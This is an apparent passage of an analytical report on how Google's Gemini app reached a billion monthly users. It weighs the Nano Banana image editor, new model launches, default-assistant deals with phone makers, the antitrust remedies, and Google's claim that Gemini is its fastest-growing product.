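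It was also free for anyone making or editing up to 100 images a day, and subscribers got up to 1,000. Asked in Tom's Guide's *Gemini is now #1 in the App Store* why free users got 100 images but only five chat prompts, Google's David Sharon said the company was responding to user demand.

Demand soon became a problem. According to *Here's why usage of Gemini's Nano Banana image editor is growing*, Woodward wrote on 11 September that "India has found" the editor, and later that Google would have to temporarily limit its use. The next day Google (2025) named India among the countries using it most.

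### The app stores and the 23 million new users

By the evening of Friday 12 September, the Gemini app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, ahead of ChatGPT, Li reported in *Google Gemini is the top free iPhone app*. It was second in Canada and the United Kingdom. By Monday it led in both countries and in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Google Gemini overtakes ChatGPT for the first time* (2025). On Google's Play Store in the United States, it rose from 26th to second in a week, but ChatGPT stayed first, All Global News reported.

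These rankings reflect how fast people are currently downloading an app, not how many use it. The download counts are more useful. Perez (2025), in *Gemini overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*, cited data from the research firm Appfigures showing that by mid-September, the month's downloads were already 45% above August's total. Gemini had 12.6 million downloads in about 15 days, compared with 8.7 million in all of August, so the daily rate had roughly tripled.

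Woodward published two counts of new users:

- **4 September.** More than 10 million people using Nano Banana were new to the Gemini app, and users had edited over 200 million images, according to 9to5Google (2025).
- **8 or 9 September.** The app had gained 23 million new users since the launch, and the number of images had passed 500 million.

The app gained the first 10 million newcomers in about nine days. It added the next 13 million in four, according to MSPoweruser's *Gemini just knocked ChatGPT off the App Store*. That is about three times the earlier daily rate.

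Many of those newcomers can't have downloaded the phone app. Appfigures put downloads at about 21 million from August 1 to mid-September, while 23 million new users arrived in just two weeks of that period. Those who didn't download the app must have used the website or reached Gemini through software already on their phones.

### How much of the 200 million came from Nano Banana

The 23 million new users equal about 12% of the 200 million that the app gained between the July and October announcements. That percentage is a poor measure of Nano Banana's full effect, because the count ended seven weeks before the October announcement, while new users were still arriving at an increasing rate.

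The app would also have grown without Nano Banana. If it had kept gaining 24 million users a month, as it did before July, it would have added about 77 million by late October. It gained roughly 123 million more than that, though rounding in Google's figures could change this difference by 50 million or more.

Google's published counts don't show how much of the unexplained growth of 123 million users came from Nano Banana. If the surge ended on 9 September, its 23 million new users would account for less than a fifth of that growth. But the app was then gaining more than three million new users a day. If it continued at that pace for another month, and all those people were still using it in October, Nano Banana could account for all of the growth.

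Later image counts suggest that the craze continued. The original model had generated 5 billion images by mid-October, according to Glitchwire (2026). That works out at about 125 million a day after 9 September, compared with 36 million a day in the first two weeks. Some of those images may come from outside the Gemini app, since developers can use the model too, and existing users may have made more images each. Still, new users probably kept joining while daily image generation more than tripled.

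The 23 million may also include people who did not come for Nano Banana. Woodward's first count covered newcomers who used the editor, according to 9to5Google, but Li described the second as all new users of the app. At the summer's pace, the app would have gained about 11 million users in those two weeks, so up to half of the 23 million might have come without the editor.

The 23 million new users also can't be compared directly with monthly users. A student who made one figurine on 5 September and never came back was one of the 23 million, but would not be in October's monthly count. Monthly counts also include people who aren't new, such as someone who tried Bard in 2023 and returned to make a figurine. Calculating one number from the other would be possible only if Google disclosed how many new users stayed and how many earlier users came back.

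Woodward told Business Insider that many of the people who came for Nano Banana went on to use Gemini for other tasks. He also described "huge growth" among people aged 18 to 34 and a shift towards women in a heavily male audience. He did not give numbers, and he had a reason to present the craze as lasting. But the change in audience suggests that Nano Banana contributed to the growth, because a continuation of the summer's growth would probably have brought in more of the same kinds of people.

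Other causes overlapped with Nano Banana that autumn. Students in many countries were returning to class, Google was giving some of them a free year of its paid plan, and it was bringing Gemini to American desktop users of Chrome (Google, 2025). The free student plan could also help explain the growth among young adults. Nano Banana is still the best candidate for a large part of the jump, because it was free and available worldwide, and both downloads and new users sped up soon after it launched. The evidence does not show exactly how much of the jump it caused.

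### Gemini 3 and higher engagement

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, with a model called Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, Pichai told investors that each user's engagement was "significantly higher", especially after "the launch of Gemini 3 in December". The December date, which appears in the remarks Google published, differs from the November release date.

When Pichai gave December as the launch date, he may have meant a later change listed in the release notes, or he may have misspoken. In November, everyone could use Gemini 3 Pro, but they had to choose "Thinking" from a menu. On 17 December, Google made a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, the app's default, so people who never opened the menu got Gemini 3 too. Gemini 3 launched on 18 November, and Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI* also put the launch in mid-November.

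Pichai did not define engagement or say how much it had risen. The increase could mean more conversations, longer ones or more days of use. Engagement per user can also rise without any growth in users. If one person asks nine questions a week and another asks one, the average is five, and it rises to nine if the second person leaves.

The app added about 31 million users a month between the October and February announcements, half the rate of the previous interval, during the Nano Banana craze. Growth was somewhat faster than in mid-2025, though rounding could account for the difference. Google also released a more capable image model, Nano Banana Pro, in this period, so any extra users might have come for better images rather than better answers.

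Pichai also called Gemini 3 Pro the most quickly adopted model in Google's history. He said it had consistently processed three times as many tokens (words or parts of words) a day as 2.5 Pro. He did not limit that comparison to the Gemini app, and existing users who switched models would raise Gemini 3 Pro's token count without raising the number of users.

### The launches of 2026

The app gained 150 million users between February and May 2026. Google released several free features in that time but does not appear to have credited any of them with the rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro became available worldwide on 19 February, with higher limits for subscribers. Nano Banana 2 replaced the original image model a week later, and by 31 March people under 18 could also generate images with it, according to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app* (2026). Google released a free Mac app on 15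 April.

On 26 March, Google began letting people transfer their chat history and a summary of their preferences to Gemini from other AI apps. This was its most direct attempt to win over those apps' users. The number of people who used the tool would be good evidence of switching, but Google does not seem to have published it.

The table below lists the better-known launches of 2026. Each entry gives the first group of users, since that group determines how much the launch could have affected the next user figure.

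| Launch | Date | Who could use it first | Effect Google reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Intelligence, which draws on the user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search | 20 January | US subscribers to the Pro and Ultra plans | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast general model | 19 May | Everyone | No number of new users |
| Gemini Omni, which makes and edits video | 19 May | Adult subscribers worldwide, with some regional limits | 40% more daily video creators by July |
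| Daily Brief, a morning summary of email, calendar and chats | 19 May | Adult US subscribers | "Users love" it |
| Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks in the background | 19 May | Testers, then adult US subscribers to Ultra | "Users love" it |

Personal Intelligence launched too late, and to too few people, to explain much of the 750 million monthly users announced on 4 February. It may have contributed to later growth as more people got access.

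None of the four May launches can explain the rise to 900 million users, because Google announced that figure at the same event. *Google’s I/O conference showed how the company is being completely rebuilt* (Oreskovic and Goldman, 2026) reported the figure and the new products together, which could easily make them seem connected. The launches could only have affected the next count, in July. By then the app had gained another 50 million users, at the same monthly rate as during that period in 2025.

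Omni is the only one of these launches for which Google reported a measured effect. Pichai told investors in July that the number of people making videos in the app each day had risen 40% since I/O. He did not give the starting number, so it is unclear how many more people that was. Many of the additional video makers were probably already using the app for something else, especially since Omni was at first only for paying subscribers.

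Spark is an even less likely source of new monthly users. Its first public users were Americans with an Ultra subscription, which started at $100 a month, and most of them presumably used Gemini already. Google expanded Spark to more people worldwide in July, according to *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026), which left little time for it to add users before the app passed one billion. Publicity about Spark might have attracted people who could not yet use it, but there is no evidence of how many.

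### A billion users without Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google meant Gemini 3.5 Pro to be its most capable model of the summer. On 19 May, it wrote that it looked forward to releasing the model "next month", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. In July, Pichai said the model was "currently in testing". Google still had not released it when the app passed one billion users in August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* (2026).

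The model itself seems to have caused the delay. Search Engine Journal relayed a Bloomberg report that Google was still trying to improve the model's abilities, particularly in coding. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded candidates because they did not improve enough on its smaller Flash models. In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a closely watched comparison of AI models.

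The Gemini app therefore grew from 900 million to one billion users without the promised flagship, while competitors had stronger models. This is good evidence that the app doesn't need the best model to grow. Someone who wants help planning a weekend trip may not know or care which model is best at writing software.

The app's growth while Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed is weaker evidence against the broader view that new models drive growth, because Google gave everyone two new Flash models in that period, Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and 3.6 Flash in July. A better free model might attract or keep more people than an advanced one that they rarely select. The app might also have grown faster if Gemini 3.5 Pro had come out on time. Its average monthly gain fell from 44 million users between February and I/O to about 36 million between I/O and the August announcement. That would fit this explanation,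 but rounding could have produced the same fall.

Google's most advanced technology seems to have little immediate effect on the user count, judging by Spark and Gemini 3.5 Pro. Hardly anyone could use Spark, and nobody outside Google's tests could use 3.5 Pro. Nano Banana was also technically impressive, but anyone could try it for free and show the result to a friend.

Google introduced three Gemini 4 models in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026). Their release could have been another test of whether launches bring in new users, but that would require a user figure from after the release, and there is none.

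### How to tell cause from coincidence

Google could test the effect of a launch by comparing daily sign-ups in countries that got a feature at different times. Suppose sign-ups rise from 100,000 to 150,000 a day in a country that has the feature, and from 100,000 to 130,000 in a similar country that is still waiting for it. Of the first country's 50,000 extra sign-ups, 30,000 would probably have come anyway, perhaps because a school year had started in both places, so the feature's effect is about 20,000 sign-ups a day. The evidence would be stronger if the second country had a similar extra rise when it got the feature.

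Google staggered several releases in this way. Personal Intelligence and Daily Brief started in the United States. In April 2026, Google extended one feature to subscribers abroad but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and Nigeria (Google, 2026). These features were all for paying subscribers, so Google would learn little from them about what attracts first-time users.

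Nano Banana would be the most interesting case, but Raisinghani said every country got it on the same day. The fashions it started, however, reached countries at different times. If sign-ups jumped first in Thailand, then in Vietnam and Indonesia, and in India around 11 September, that would link them to the pictures people were sharing. A rise on the first day of term in each country would instead suggest that students were coming for help with schoolwork. If people were joining mainly to use the editor, sign-ups should also have slowed when Google temporarily restricted it.

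Outside researchers could do part of this with daily download estimates for each country. Those estimates would miss people who used the website or an assistant already installed on their phones. Judging by the Appfigures numbers, those people were a substantial part of the September newcomers.

Sign-ups would still not show how many people kept using Gemini. To find that out, Google would have to check how many of the people who joined in September 2025 were using the app a month later, and for what. It could also give a new feature to a random half of its existing users and see whether they return more often than the other half. This trial could show that the feature keeps people using Gemini, but not that it brings in new users, because everyone in the trial would already be using the app. Google already releases some features to only part of its audience, as it did with two experimental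 layouts in November 2025.

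## How much growth came from being the built-in assistant

Default placement means being the product already installed on a device, or the one that opens with its standard button or voice command. Google Assistant long held that position on Android phones, and Google has been giving it to Gemini. On the day Google announced a billion users, SiliconANGLE concluded that "a meaningful share" of them had come through a default rather than a deliberate download, but it gave no numbers. The available evidence makes a large share plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

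### How a habit becomes a Gemini session

Tom, a hypothetical Android owner, has told his phone "Hey Google, set a timer for ten minutes" most evenings since 2018. The phone listens for the first two words, opens its default assistant and passes on the rest of the sentence. That assistant was Google Assistant until Gemini replaced it, either because Tom accepted an offer to switch or because Google switched his phone over. Now when he says the same sentence, Gemini sets the timer. Holding down the power button also opens Gemini instead of Google Assistant.

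Tom has not downloaded anything or changed his routine. Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant* explains that "Hey Google" opens Gemini on any device where Gemini is available. Gemini takes over some preferences and history from the old assistant. In most countries, it checks whom the owner recently called or messaged to better identify which contact they mean.

Google appears to count voice commands, so Tom probably becomes a monthly user with that first timer, whether or not he uses Gemini for anything else. If he only ever sets timers, Google has gained a Gemini user by changing the software that handles something he already did. But if he later asks Gemini to explain a letter from his landlord, having it as the default has introduced him to something he might never have tried.

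### The deals with phone makers

Google can choose the default assistant on its own phones, and it made Gemini the default on the Pixel 9 series in August 2024. Other manufacturers have to agree to make Gemini the default on theirs, and Google pays them to do so.

Google's agreement with Samsung took effect worldwide on 1 January 2025 and was due to run until the end of 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025 in the US search antitrust case. For a new phone or tablet to qualify for payments, Samsung had to install the Gemini app and make both "Hey Google" and a long press of the side key open Gemini by default. Devices that people already owned could qualify too, so the deal could have had an effect within months, even before Samsung's customers bought new phones.

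Google paid Samsung a bounty for activated devices, a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue, and fixed monthly sums that depended on usage targets. Samsung therefore had a reason to get people using Gemini, since installing it was not enough to earn the full payment. The amounts are blacked out in the public version of the opinion.

Google's deals with Motorola were narrower. From June 2024, Motorola had to put the Gemini app and the storage service Google One on the home screen of four models, and Google paid it a bounty for Gemini subscriptions. Google also paid Motorola to market Google services on its Razr and Edge phones until the end of 2024. Motorola could not spend that money promoting other companies' assistants.

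### The retirement of Google Assistant

Google first let Android owners choose Gemini as their assistant in February 2024, and it started removing the older option, Google Assistant, two and a half years later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | Google announces that Google Assistant will leave most phones later in the year |
| December 2025 | Google postpones the change to 2026 |
| 4 August 2026 | Google emails users that removal will start in a month |
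| 11 August 2026 | Google announces one billion monthly Gemini users |
| 4 September 2026 | Google's start date for the removal, which it expects to take a few weeks |
| 28 September 2026 | The removal appears to be reaching users widely |

*The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* (Marquardt, 2025) set out Google's original plan to replace Assistant with Gemini on mobile devices. Google later said it needed more time to "deliver a seamless transition", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini will replace Google Assistant on Android in 2026*. A community manager for the Gemini app posted the new timeline, according to Business Today's *Google to replace its Assistant with Gemini on Android devices by 2026* (2025).

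The final removal of Google Assistant from Android phones cannot explain Gemini's one billion monthly users, because Google announced that figure before the removal. In early August, the Gemini app still had a "Switch to Google Assistant" option (Li, 2026, *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*). By late September that option was disappearing, according to *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026), and Simons could not find it on any of three phones (2026, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*). Earlier switches from Assistant to Gemini, which users could reverse, could still have brought in many users, since plenty of people never change their phone's settings.

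Marquardt wrote in March 2025 that "millions of people" had already switched from Google Assistant to Gemini. The app had 350 million monthly users that month. If 100 million or more had come from Google Assistant, Google would probably have said more than "millions". This is weak evidence, because companies use the word loosely, and Google may not have counted people whose new phones came with Gemini as having switched.

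The number of people who stayed with Google Assistant until the end is also unknown because Google has not disclosed it, according to Gizchina's *Google Assistant Is Ending on Android. What Does It Mean for Users?* (2026). In 2020, Google put the assistant's total audience at more than 500 million people a month, including those who used it on speakers. If 100 million people were still using it on their phones in September 2026 and not yet using Gemini, its removal could have taken Gemini to about 1.1 billion users. Google's "1B+" figure in October is consistent with that increase, but also with almost none. Some of the remaining Assistant users may have stopped talking to their phones instead of switching. Simons noted that some users found the old assistant more reliable for controlling their homes, and that it could carry out some commands offline that Gemini could not.

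The change also leaves out some phones. According to Google's page, Gemini requires at least 2 GB of memory and Android 9 or later, and it isn't available on Android Go, a version of Android for cheaper phones. On devices where Gemini is unavailable, "Hey Google" still opens Google Assistant.

### Watches, cars, televisions and Chrome

When Gemini becomes the assistant on a phone, it also becomes the assistant on paired watches, compatible headphones, and cars that run Android Auto from the phone, according to the August email from Google reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026). These devices probably add more sessions than users, because their owners already have Gemini on their phones. Someone who speaks to an assistant only while driving would be an exception.

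Cars with Google's software built in kept Google Assistant after 4 September. The September removal also didn't include televisions and home speakers, for which Google has separate plans. Gemini was already on some Google TV devices when the app reached one billion monthly users.

Gemini in Chrome could reach people who never use an assistant on their phone. Google began offering it to desktop Chrome users in the United States in September 2025, but may not count them among the app's monthly users. If Google does count them, Chrome could also account for some of that autumn's growth.

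### Free and bundled plans

Google has also offered its paid plan for free, including for a year to students in several countries. In India, Google and the mobile operator Reliance Jio offered 18 free months of Google AI Pro to customers on unlimited 5G plans, starting with those aged 18 to 25.

The companies announced the Indian offer on 30 October 2025, the day after Google reported 650 million monthly users, so it played no part in the jump to that figure. The app then grew only half as fast until February. The offer produced no visible jump, though it may have prevented a sharper slowdown.

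A free subscription does not necessarily add a monthly user. The basic app is already free, so many people who accepted the offer may have been using it before. Google's plan also includes online storage, and some people may have signed up for that and never opened Gemini. The offers could have affected how much people used the app more than how many people used it.

### The argument that the billion came by default

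Gemini is in Android, Chrome, Search and Workspace, where rivals cannot put their own assistants so easily, and SiliconANGLE's argument starts from this reach. But the monthly count appears to leave out Search and Workspace, so Gemini's presence there could add users only indirectly, by making people curious about the app. Phones matter most. BusinessGhana mentioned Samsung phones, Workspace and Chrome when it reported the app's growth to March 2025, and the Samsung deal is the most likely of these to have added many users by then.

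Having the built-in assistant on a phone does not make someone a monthly user unless they use it. Many people in the United States appear to do so. Sensor Tower estimates that about twice as many Android users there used Gemini through the built-in assistant as through the standalone app.

It is much harder to show that those people would not have used Gemini otherwise. Sensor Tower estimated how people opened Gemini, which doesn't show why they opened it. If a friend shows Tom a picture made with Nano Banana, he may hold down the power button to try it himself. He then arrives through the default, but he came for the image editor and would probably have downloaded an app to get it. The default may still have helped, because some people who would press a button to try the editor wouldn't bother to download an app. For those users, the launch and the placement both deserve credit.

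The timing only partly supports the argument that growth came from being the built-in assistant. The Samsung agreement began in the middle of the rise from 90 million to 350 million users and covered phones already in use, so it may well explain part of that growth. Nano Banana is a more likely explanation for the jump of 200 million users between July and October 2025, because phone defaults did not change on a similar scale in those months.

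Default placement may explain the steady growth between the jumps better than the jumps themselves. People replace their phones all year round, and Google was moving existing owners to Gemini gradually. Both would add users every month, even without a popular launch. This would fit the app's nearly straight line of growth, but word of mouth and a run of smaller launches could produce a similar line.

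### What 100 million iPhone users imply

Gemini is not the built-in assistant on iPhones, so the more than 100 million iOS users reported in Google's August post had to install the app or visit the website. If that figure is monthly, up to 900 million of the billion users used Gemini only on other devices.

Those 900 million include people who use only the website or a computer, and Android owners who chose to download the app, so not all of them came by default. If the iOS figure is a weekly or daily count rather than a monthly one, the monthly number of iPhone users is higher and the remainder is smaller.

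iPhone owners do offer a rough comparison with a population that has no default. Suppose there are three Android phones for every iPhone, and Gemini is equally popular with both groups when people have to seek it out. The 100 million users on iOS would then correspond to 300 million on Android. That leaves 600 million of the billion for default placement, the website and computers to explain.

But the two groups differ in more than their default assistant. Nano Banana was especially popular in India and Indonesia, where most people have Android phones, so Gemini could be more popular on Android even if it weren't the default. Some iPhone owners may already have been loyal to ChatGPT. The 600 million is therefore better treated as an unexplained amount than as an estimate of the default's effect.

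Sensor Tower's ratio implies that half to two thirds of Gemini's American Android users reach it only through the built-in route. The table shows another rough estimate, which applies that range to Gemini's Android users worldwide. It assumes a billion users in all, 100 million of them on iOS, and no overlap between the groups.

| Users only on the website or a computer | Users on Android | Android users who reach Gemini only through the built-in route |
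|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 800 million | 400 to 533 million |
| 300 million | 600 million | 300 to 400 million |
| 500 million | 400 million | 200 to 267 million |

Every row shows hundreds of millions of people, which makes SiliconANGLE's "meaningful share" believable. But the ratio comes from one country, almost a year before Gemini reached a billion monthly users, and the number of website users is a guess. The last column also includes everyone who, like Tom, pressed the button because they wanted the image editor, so the number who use Gemini only because it is the default must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

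Apple's new version of Siri, which arrived with iOS 27 in September 2026, also runs on Gemini, as Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Land noted. That makes Google's models part of the iPhone's default assistant, but a person who asks Siri a question isn't using the Gemini app. The new Siri also came too late to affect the one billion figure.

### What the antitrust court decided

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In 2024, the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly through exclusive contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and in browsers. At the hearings on remedies in spring 2025, the government argued that Google was doing the same for Gemini. David Dahlquist of the Justice Department said Google was paying Samsung an "enormous sum" every month, according to Michigan Public's *Why Google's search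 engine trial is about AI* (2025).

Dmitry Shevelenko, an executive at the AI search company Perplexity, testified that no mobile device in the United States came with Perplexity preinstalled, despite the company's many attempts. He compared Google's control to that of a "mob boss". Google's lawyer John Schmidtlein replied that ChatGPT had "more distribution than anyone".

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that competition in generative AI was strong and that rivals had won some deals. Apple had built ChatGPT into its devices, and Motorola had agreed to preload Perplexity. But Perplexity would not be on Motorola's home screen or open with a voice command, so it would lack the placement that leads people to open Gemini out of habit. Samsung's contract with Google also left Samsung free to offer other companies' AI services, including through other buttons and voice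 commands.

The ruling that Google had broken the law concerned search, and the court did not find that Gemini owed its growth to illegal contracts. Judge Amit Mehta included Gemini in the remedies so that Google could not use "the same anticompetitive playbook" for AI. Google itself accepted that the court could restrict how it distributes the Gemini app. According to the September opinion and a summary by the U.S. Department of Justice, Google may not:

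- make exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app, or stop a partner from offering a rival AI product at the same time;
- refuse a manufacturer the Play Store or another Google app unless it also installs or promotes Gemini;
- make payments for placing one app, such as Search, depend on the placement of another, such as Gemini;
- make those payments depend on keeping Gemini in place for more than a year.

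Google is still allowed to pay manufacturers to install Gemini and make it the default. The court rejected a ban on such payments because it expected a ban to seriously harm the companies that receive them. It also declined to make Google sell Chrome or show users a screen where they choose between products.

The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025. In the accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Mehta limited the AI rules to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. That covers the Gemini app, but not every AI feature in Gmail or Google Photos.

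Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reported that the judgment requires Google to renegotiate default contracts for its search engine or AI app every year. In *Judge limits Google's default search deals to one year*, Search Engine Land expected this to end Google's long-term agreements with companies such as Samsung. The change may matter less for Gemini, because the three-year Samsung contract already let the two companies exit each year. A competitor can now try to outbid Google each year, but it still has to offer Samsung enough to give up Google's payments.

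The restrictions apply mainly to Google's deals with other companies. The court also rejected a proposed rule against Google favouring its own products, so the judgment does not appear to prevent Google from making Gemini the default on Pixel phones or replacing Google Assistant with it. Google began the final removal of Assistant nine months after the judgment.

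## Is Gemini Google's fastest-growing product ever?

Pichai called Gemini "our fastest growing product ever, and our 14th to hit the 1B-user mark" in his X post announcing the billion users. iPhone in Canada's *Google Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026) reproduced the text. Google wrote on its blog that passing a billion monthly users made the app "the fastest-growing product in Google's history". Google didn't explain in either post how it measured growth, when it started counting, or which products it compared.

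"Fastest growing" could mean that, of all Google's products, Gemini took the least time to get from launch to a billion users, gained the most users in a year, or grew its user numbers by the largest percentage. Google's blog post best fits the first meaning, because it presents the record as a result of reaching a billion. PYMNTS also used that meaning in its headline, which called Gemini Google's fastest product to a billion users.

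### How long Gemini took

Google announced one billion monthly users for Gemini about 41 months after it opened Bard to the public in March 2023, and 30 months after it renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024.

The 41-month figure is fairer. Google renamed Bard Gemini in February 2024, so counting from then would credit Gemini with everyone who was already using Bard.

Google Photos is the best-documented rival. It launched at the I/O conference in 2015 and passed a billion users in the summer of 2019, according to Schoon's *Google Photos has over 1 billion users*. The other milestone dates below come from that article, SlashGear's *Google Celebrates Its Billion-User Products* (2015), and The Next Web's *Gmail catches up to other Google products with 1 billion monthly users* (2016).

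| Product | Launch | When it had a billion users | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, from the new name | February 2024 | August 2026 | 30 months |
| Gemini app, from Bard | March 2023 | August 2026 | 41 months |
| Google Photos | May 2015 | Summer 2019 | About 49 months |
| Google Play | March 2012 | By February 2016 | At most 47 months |
| Google Drive | April 2012 | Between February 2016 and summer 2019 | More than 45 months |
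| Chrome | September 2008 | By May 2015 | At most 81 months |
| Gmail | April 2004 | By February 2016 | About 140 months |

Gemini reached a billion users faster than Photos from either starting date. It would be slower only if it had started by July 2022, eight months before Bard opened. It seems a stretch to treat Gemini as a continuation of Google Assistant, which it replaced on Android phones, because Bard began as a separate website and Google ran the two side by side for years. Counting from Assistant would make Gemini's rise at least six years long, since Assistant was already widely used in 2020.

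Several times in the table are only upper or lower limits, because Google tends to announce that a product has a billion users without saying when it reached them. Drive was not among the seven products with a billion users that The Next Web listed in February 2016, so it was slower than Gemini. To beat Gemini's 41 months, Chrome would have needed a billion users by early 2012, three years before Pichai presented the figure at I/O.

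Google Play, the Android app store, is a closer call. If it had a billion users by the summer of 2015, it got there in less than 41 months. But Play also began as a new name for an existing product, Android Market, which opened in 2008. If both products are timed from their predecessors, Play would have needed a billion users by March 2012, when it got its new name, to match Gemini. If both are timed from their new names, it would have needed them by September 2014 to match Gemini's 30 months. Play can therefore beat Gemini easily only if the count includes Gemini's time as Bard but excludes Play's time as Android Market.

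### Which products Google counts

At I/O in May 2026, Pichai counted 13 Google products with at least a billion users each. Five of them had more than 3 billion. He did not name the 13 in his published remarks.

Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026) did name them: Search, Gmail, Drive, Chrome, Maps, Play, Calendar, Photos, Android, Discover, Lens, YouTube and Messages. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) gave the same list, except that it had Authenticator, an app that generates login codes, instead of Discover, the feed of articles in the Google app.

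Neither outlet credited its list to a Google document, so neither list is confirmed as Google's own. The lists share 12 names and have the same five largest products, which suggests a common source. Perhaps both writers copied a slide of logos and one of them misread an icon.

The lists also help rule out other rivals. Photos was Google's ninth product to reach a billion users, and Schoon named the other eight in 2019. Calendar, Messages, Lens, and either Discover or Authenticator must have reached a billion after Photos did. Calendar, Authenticator and Messages had been available for more than four years by then, so they were slower than Gemini.

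Lens, which identifies things in pictures, only came out in 2017, and Discover got its name in 2018. It is unclear when either passed a billion users. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for Google's claim, because either could have done it in under 41 months.

### A larger audience

Gemini also had far more potential users than the older products. When Gmail launched in 2004, only about a billion people used the internet, so it could not have reached a billion users quickly. When Photos launched in May 2015, Android had just over a billion users, by Pichai's count at the time. By May 2026, Android had more than 3 billion, according to Neowin and Thurrott.

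Relative to the audience available, Photos may well have grown faster than Gemini. Gemini took 41 months to reach a billion users, equivalent to at most a third of Android's current total. A third of Android's 2015 total was about 333 million, which Photos would have reached after 16 months if it gained users at a steady rate. Even if Android had doubled to 2 billion users in the meantime, Photos would have reached a third of that after about 33 months. These numbers are only illustrative, because Photos probably grew more slowly at first and both products also have users without Android phones.

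That would not make Pichai's claim false. A film that breaks the box-office record partly because ticket prices have risen still holds the record. But it does make Gemini's record poor evidence that people took to Gemini more eagerly than to Gmail or Photos.

Gemini was also at a disadvantage because ChatGPT was already popular when Bard opened, whereas Photos had no single famous rival to catch up with. Gmail did have strong competition, which The Next Web gave as a reason for its slow rise. Being built into Android phones helped Gemini, but Chrome, Play and Photos have also been built into many of them.

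### AI Mode and AI Overviews

AI Mode is a stricter test because Google launched it after Gemini, when the internet was already about as large as it is now. It opened in the United States in May 2025, and a year later *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026) reported that it had passed a billion monthly active users. Pichai said at I/O that it had done so "in just a year". Counting from the first experiment in March 2025 gives 14 months, and counting from the worldwide expansion in October 2025, as Pichai did in July 2026, gives about seven. All three figures are less than half of the 30 months Gemini took.

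AI Overviews probably reached a billion users faster still. Google seems to have first mentioned that number on 28 October 2024, about five months after the launch. *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* (Venkatachary, 2024) gave it as a forecast that depended on an expansion to more than 100 countries starting that week. Until then, AI Overviews had been on by default in only seven countries, according to *Google AI Overviews Rolling Out To 100+ Countries & Billion+ Users* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024). Even if the forecast was much too optimistic, AI Overviews must have passed a billion in less time than Gemini took, because it had over 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, two years after its launch.

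Measured by time, Google's claim can therefore be true only if neither of these counts as a product. It is reasonable not to count AI Overviews, which Cai (2026) called a feature in Search. The summaries appear whether or not people want them, so someone can become a user just by looking up a train time.

AI Mode is harder to classify because Google has always described it as part of Search. Pichai called it "our biggest upgrade to Search ever", and Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights* called it the company's "most powerful AI Search experience". In July 2026 Pichai told investors that Google had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience". By November, Haynes (2026) wrote in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search were "becoming one product".

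AI Mode also started with an audience that new products don't have, because Search already had more than 3 billion users. Only about a third of those users, who were already on the page, had to try AI Mode in a given month for it to reach one billion.

YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video format, grew in a similar way. Google began testing it in India in September 2020, according to Google's *Two years of YouTube Shorts*. By June 2022 it had 1.5 billion logged-in monthly users, or 75% of YouTube's total, according to 9to5Google's *YouTube Shorts has over 1.5 billion users* (2022). That took 21 months, about half as long as Gemini took to reach a billion. Neither list of 13 products includes Shorts. If AI Mode counts as a product, Shorts probably should too, and then Gemini was far from the record.

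There is also a good case that AI Mode is a product. It has its own name, launch date and button in the Google app, and Pichai reports its monthly active users separately, as he does for Gemini. People have to choose to use it, unlike AI Overviews. Google merged the two only around the time AI Mode passed a billion users, so the merger is weak evidence against its having been a product while it was growing.

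The strongest evidence for counting AI Mode as a product is that Neowin and Thurrott both listed Lens among the 13 products, although people often use Lens from inside Search or the Google app. If Lens counts, AI Mode probably should too. Gemini is not entirely separate from older products either, since many Android owners open it with the button that used to open Google Assistant.

Google may have counted AI Mode among the 13, which would make both published lists wrong. But then Google's own list would include a product that reached a billion users in about a third of the time Gemini took.

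Google's claim depends on leaving out AI Mode, which the company classifies as part of Search. Leaving it out is defensible. Google probably did not choose this classification just to protect Gemini's record, because it was already using it when Gemini had fewer than half a billion users.

### Users gained and percentage growth

Gemini's largest yearly gain in the published figures was 560 million monthly users, from 90 million in October 2024 to 650 million in October 2025. Photos would have had to gain more than half of its first billion users in a single year to match that. Gmail added only about 100 million in the eight months before it reached a billion. Android and YouTube are more likely to have matched Gemini's gain, since both have more than 3 billion users and must have had some very large yearly gains. Google's announcement didn't include those figures, so it is plausible but unproven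 that Gemini holds the record for most users gained in a year.

Gemini is not Google's fastest-growing product if AI Mode counts, because AI Mode gained about a billion users in a year. AI Overviews also gained more users than Gemini between October 2024 and May 2026. It grew by 1.5 billion, from a forecast 1 billion to 2.5 billion, while Gemini grew by 810 million, from 90 million to 900 million.

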